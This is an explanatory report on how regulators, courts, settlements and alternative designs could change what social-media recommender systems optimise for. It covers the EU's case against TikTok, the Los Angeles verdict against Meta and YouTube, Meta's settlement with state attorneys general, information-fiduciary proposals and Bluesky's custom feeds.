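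The proposal defines long-term value as what users want when they deliberate and look ahead. Evidence of it has to come from wishes that users express, for example through settings or surveys, rather than from ambiguous behaviour. However, each platform can choose its own measure, and the group accepts that some may track daily use. A company could then run an honest year-long test, pass its audit and report that value had risen because more people had formed a habit. As a check, the group suggests that public authorities run their own surveys of users on different platforms, as regulators in Britain and Australia already do.

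The proposed disclosures are also imprecise. Because companies may call their weights trade secrets, they would report only which quarter of the range each weight falls in. If replies already had the largest weight, a company could double that weight without changing the published figure. The group also left some disclosures out of its American proposals because of free-speech law. It asks platforms to measure and publish the harm their recommenders do to people at risk, but only outside the United States.

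Few companies disclose even this much voluntarily. The group reviewed existing disclosures and found that only TikTok and Snap had said anything about how they weighted signals. Both said that engagement counted most. None of the platforms said how it judged its teams.

### What published code can show

X has since published the weights as well as the code. Without the weights, an outsider could not tell whether the careful post about a tax rule would rank above the provocative one.

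Outsiders who have the weights still need the trained model and the user's history to calculate a real post's score. They also cannot confirm that X runs the published code. X's announcement of new models in October 2026 made the August release a less certain guide to the feed.

Community Notes is easier to check because X also publishes the ratings. A company can't publish the equivalent data for a feed without exposing what people read, so giving an auditor confidential access is more realistic. But an auditor can only report what the company's objective is, so someone with authority over the company has to require a better one.

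### Europe's case against TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since 2023. A service with more than 45 million users in the EU must disclose the main parameters of its recommenders and offer a version of each that is not based on profiling the user. It must also assess the risks its systems create, reduce them and pay for independent audits.

The Act therefore doesn't tell a company what to maximise. In practice, the feeds without profiling are chronological or otherwise not personalised, and Moehring and colleagues report that few people use them, because they are hard to find and understand. They add that if users try a poor alternative and switch back, the platform can claim that people prefer ranking by engagement.

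The duty to reduce risks could change more. In February 2026, the European Commission published its first findings on addictive design in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said that TikTok had not properly assessed how they could harm users. It also considers TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that the Commission wants TikTok to change its basic design by phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

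In July, the Commission issued further preliminary findings on minors' safety, according to Chen's *EU says TikTok hasn’t done enough to ensure minors' safety* (2026). On 6 November, it issued preliminary findings on the ranking itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. This comes close to a ruling on the objective, because such a feed works by learning from interactions. TikTok called these findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

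The maximum fine is 6% of annual revenue, which would be about $11 billion based on the reported 2025 revenue target of $186 billion cited by Computer Weekly. A fine that large could outweigh the profit from a more compulsive feed. But the Commission opened its investigation in February 2024 and these findings are still preliminary, and a feed can change many times in that period.

A negotiated outcome can come sooner. The part of the case on advertising transparency ended in December 2025, when TikTok accepted binding commitments, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. A similar commitment on ranking would have to be specific enough for an auditor to test. For example, it could cap the share of videos about body image in a teenager's session.

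### Feeds for minors and free speech

American states have focused on children. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act and New York's SAFE for Kids Act limit the personal data that companies can use to build a minor's feed.

Companies argue that ordering posts is an editorial choice, like a newspaper's choice of front page, and that the First Amendment protects it from government interference. Courts have blocked many state laws on social media for this reason. In 2024, the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show under its own standards as protected expression. But it left open whether the same protection covers an algorithm that responds "solely to how users act online".

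Later that year, a federal district court refused to block California's limits on feeds. As Moehring and colleagues explain, the judge distinguished parts of an algorithm that convey a point of view, such as content moderation, from functional parts, such as optimising for time spent. An appeals court then ruled that Meta would have to take part itself in a challenge to how the law applies to its services. Meta filed its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) in November 2025.

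If other courts accept the distinction, American law could restrain a company from maximising time spent but could hardly require it to favour accurate posts. A rule that false claims must rank lower would make the government a judge of what is true, and companies would have a much stronger claim that the rule interferes with speech. A company that stopped pursuing engagement to comply with a limit on maximising time spent could still rank posts by its owner's opinions.

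Disclosure laws face a similar objection. An appeals court found in 2024 that California probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms explain how they moderate categories such as hate speech. A more technical Minnesota law, passed the same year, requires platforms to disclose how they weigh quality and users' stated preferences against engagement, and to report every product experiment on more than 1,000 users.

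### The Los Angeles verdict

Courts can also act after the harm has happened. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing and running their services and had failed to warn users of the risks. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jury awarded $6 million to Kaley, a 20-year-old who said using the services from a young age had led to addiction and depression. It put 70% of the responsibility on Meta.

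Section 230, a 1996 US law, generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers avoided it by suing over design features, such as infinite scroll and autoplay. Judge Carolyn Kuhl upheld the verdict in June. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had caused harm independently of the content, according to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*.

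The law professor Eric Goldman had already objected to the rulings that let such cases proceed, in Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Court Dismisses School Districts’ Lawsuits Over Social Media “Addiction”* (2024). One difficulty is separating design from content, because an endless feed hooks people only if the posts interest them. The distinction is clear enough for autoplay, but a recommender's whole function is to choose content. Meta filed its appeal in July, and YouTube said it would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

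Meta's share of the award is $4.2 million, which it earns in about 11 minutes. The threat comes from the number of similar cases, which Legal Reader puts at more than 3,300 in California's state courts alone. If each ended in a $6 million award, the total would be nearly $20 billion, but the actual total would probably be far lower because the claims differ and many would fail.

The second Los Angeles case ended in settlements, without a verdict. TikTok and YouTube settled before the trial, Meta settled after jury selection began, and Snap settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). A settlement with an individual compensates that person but does not establish a rule that other companies must follow.

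### What Meta agreed to change

In August 2026, days into a trial, Meta and nearly all the state attorneys general reached a proposed settlement worth up to about $17 billion that would require changes to the product. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms, which were subject to court approval and include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and an option to have a feed that is not personalised. Only a parent can lift the time limits.

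One advantage of a time limit is that enforcing it doesn't require measuring welfare. It caps the unwanted part of a long session but also cuts off some viewing that a teenager would value on reflection. During the permitted two hours, Meta can still fill the personalised feed with whatever holds attention best, because none of the announced terms sets an objective for the feed. The privacy group EPIC explains that teenagers get this feed unless they or their parents choose otherwise.

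Kopp (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine*. Meta still earns nearly all its money by selling attention, and the payments, spread over ten years, would cost it about ten days' profit a year. She also points out that the protections depend on Meta's own systems to identify children.

Meta's teen social media settlement gives an independent auditor access to the company's staff, systems and raw data. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that Meta must correct any material weakness the auditor finds but need not follow its other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told them that the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. Parents and researchers would then have to trust the states to act on them. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor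 at Emory University, told Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, that the deal could be a "Trojan horse" that steers regulation towards industry self-regulation. He saw no duty of care or real disclosure of harm in it.

The settlement addresses the problem of rivals that don't adopt similar limits. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable terms, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour, the night block will grow from six hours to nine, and Meta will pay about $5 billion more. Stricter limits cost Meta less when teenagers can't easily avoid them by switching apps. But a company with billions of users can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than a newcomer, and Lawrence fears the rules will keep out platforms with better business models.

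In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, Jackson (2026) reports that some critics think the states won terms from Meta that courts would have struck down as unconstitutional in a law. A settlement can go further than a law because the company consents, but it binds only that company.

Laws against misleading consumers may be the simplest way to enforce a company's stated objective. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about data privacy and its handling of hate speech, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Meta said it would appeal. Prosecutors could make a similar argument against a company that promised to put users above revenue while its internal documents showed the opposite, though companies might respond by promising less.

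### A duty of loyalty

A legal duty to users would apply whatever a company had promised. The law professor Jack Balkin proposed one in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor or lawyer, whom the law requires to act in a client's interest. Clients have to reveal private information and can't easily judge the advice they get, so the law forbids professionals to use that information against them. Balkin argues that people depend on digital companies in a similar way, and that these companies should owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty.

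He also uses this to respond to the free-speech objection. A lawyer who betrays a client's secret can't claim a First Amendment right to do so, because the duty comes from the relationship and not from the government's dislike of what the lawyer said. A duty of loyalty might forbid a company that runs a recommender from exploiting a prediction that a particular user will keep scrolling after she wants to stop.

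Lina Khan and David Pozen criticise the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argue that a doctor's income doesn't normally depend on making patients act against their own interests, but a platform funded by targeted advertising has a conflict of interest built into its business. Its directors also owe duties to shareholders. Khan and Pozen worry that a vague duty to users would make such companies look respectable and distract from stronger measures, such as breaking them up. Balkin replies that directors must obey the law even when this costs shareholders money, so a legal duty to users would take priority.

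His reply answers the point about shareholders, but courts would still have to decide what a duty of loyalty requires of a company when it designs a ranking formula. A strict reading might rule out most advertising based on behaviour, while a loose one might require only a settings page. The company would also owe the duty only to its users, so it could comply while showing someone the falsehoods she wants, or abuse of people she dislikes. Senators introduced a bill to create duties of this kind, the Data Care Act, in 2018, but Congress did not pass it.

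### Public broadcasters and subscriptions

A different owner could remove the conflict between integrity and revenue. At Swedish Radio, a tax-funded public broadcaster, editors rate each news item for its importance, how long it will stay relevant and public-service qualities such as reporting from the scene. An algorithm uses these ratings to order the items in the broadcaster's app. In effect, its value function uses editorial judgement where other recommenders use predicted clicks.

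This is feasible partly because Swedish Radio chooses from its own journalism, so it doesn't have to decide how to handle rumours posted by strangers. Editors can't rate the millions of posts on a social network. A publicly owned broadcaster still has a reason to pursue engagement, because it will struggle to justify its funding if few people use it. Public ownership also creates a risk that a government with control of the budget will try to influence the ranking.

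Subscriptions free a company from advertisers, but not from the weaknesses of retention as a goal. Moehring and colleagues cite a 2024 Harris Poll in which almost half of Generation Z users regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat. Far fewer regretted Netflix, which fits the case for subscriptions. But far fewer also regretted YouTube, which depends heavily on advertising, so regret may depend more on the kind of service than on who pays for it.

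### Letting users choose someone else's ranking

Bluesky separates ranking from the rest of the network. Anyone can run a feed service that sends the app an ordered list of posts, and users can add that feed alongside Bluesky's own. If the feed's operator starts to favour advertisers, users can switch to another feed without losing their friends or followers. This removes much of the lock-in that keeps people on a network they dislike.

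Uptake seems to depend heavily on how the choice is designed. Most controls attract few users, but about a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were already using X's chronological feed, which is a tab beside the default. They were paid volunteers, so the share among all users may differ. On Bluesky, the independent news feed in Gaffney and colleagues' planned test had about 9,000 users, enough for an experiment but a tiny fraction of the network's tens of millions of accounts.

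Independent rankers also need money. A volunteer can run a simple feed, but predicting survey answers or checking claims for millions of people is expensive, and a ranker that sold advertisements would have the conflict of interest it was meant to avoid. On most networks, an independent ranker would also need the owner's permission. In 2021, Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to Louis Barclay, whose browser extension let people empty their feeds by unfollowing everyone at once.

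Most people keep the default, so Moehring and colleagues would regulate defaults as well as give users a choice. They would require platforms to optimise minors' feeds for long-term value by default, and to give minors a non-personalised feed if the platform knows too little about what serves them. They would also require a long-term value default for adults outside the United States, where they expect fewer constitutional obstacles.
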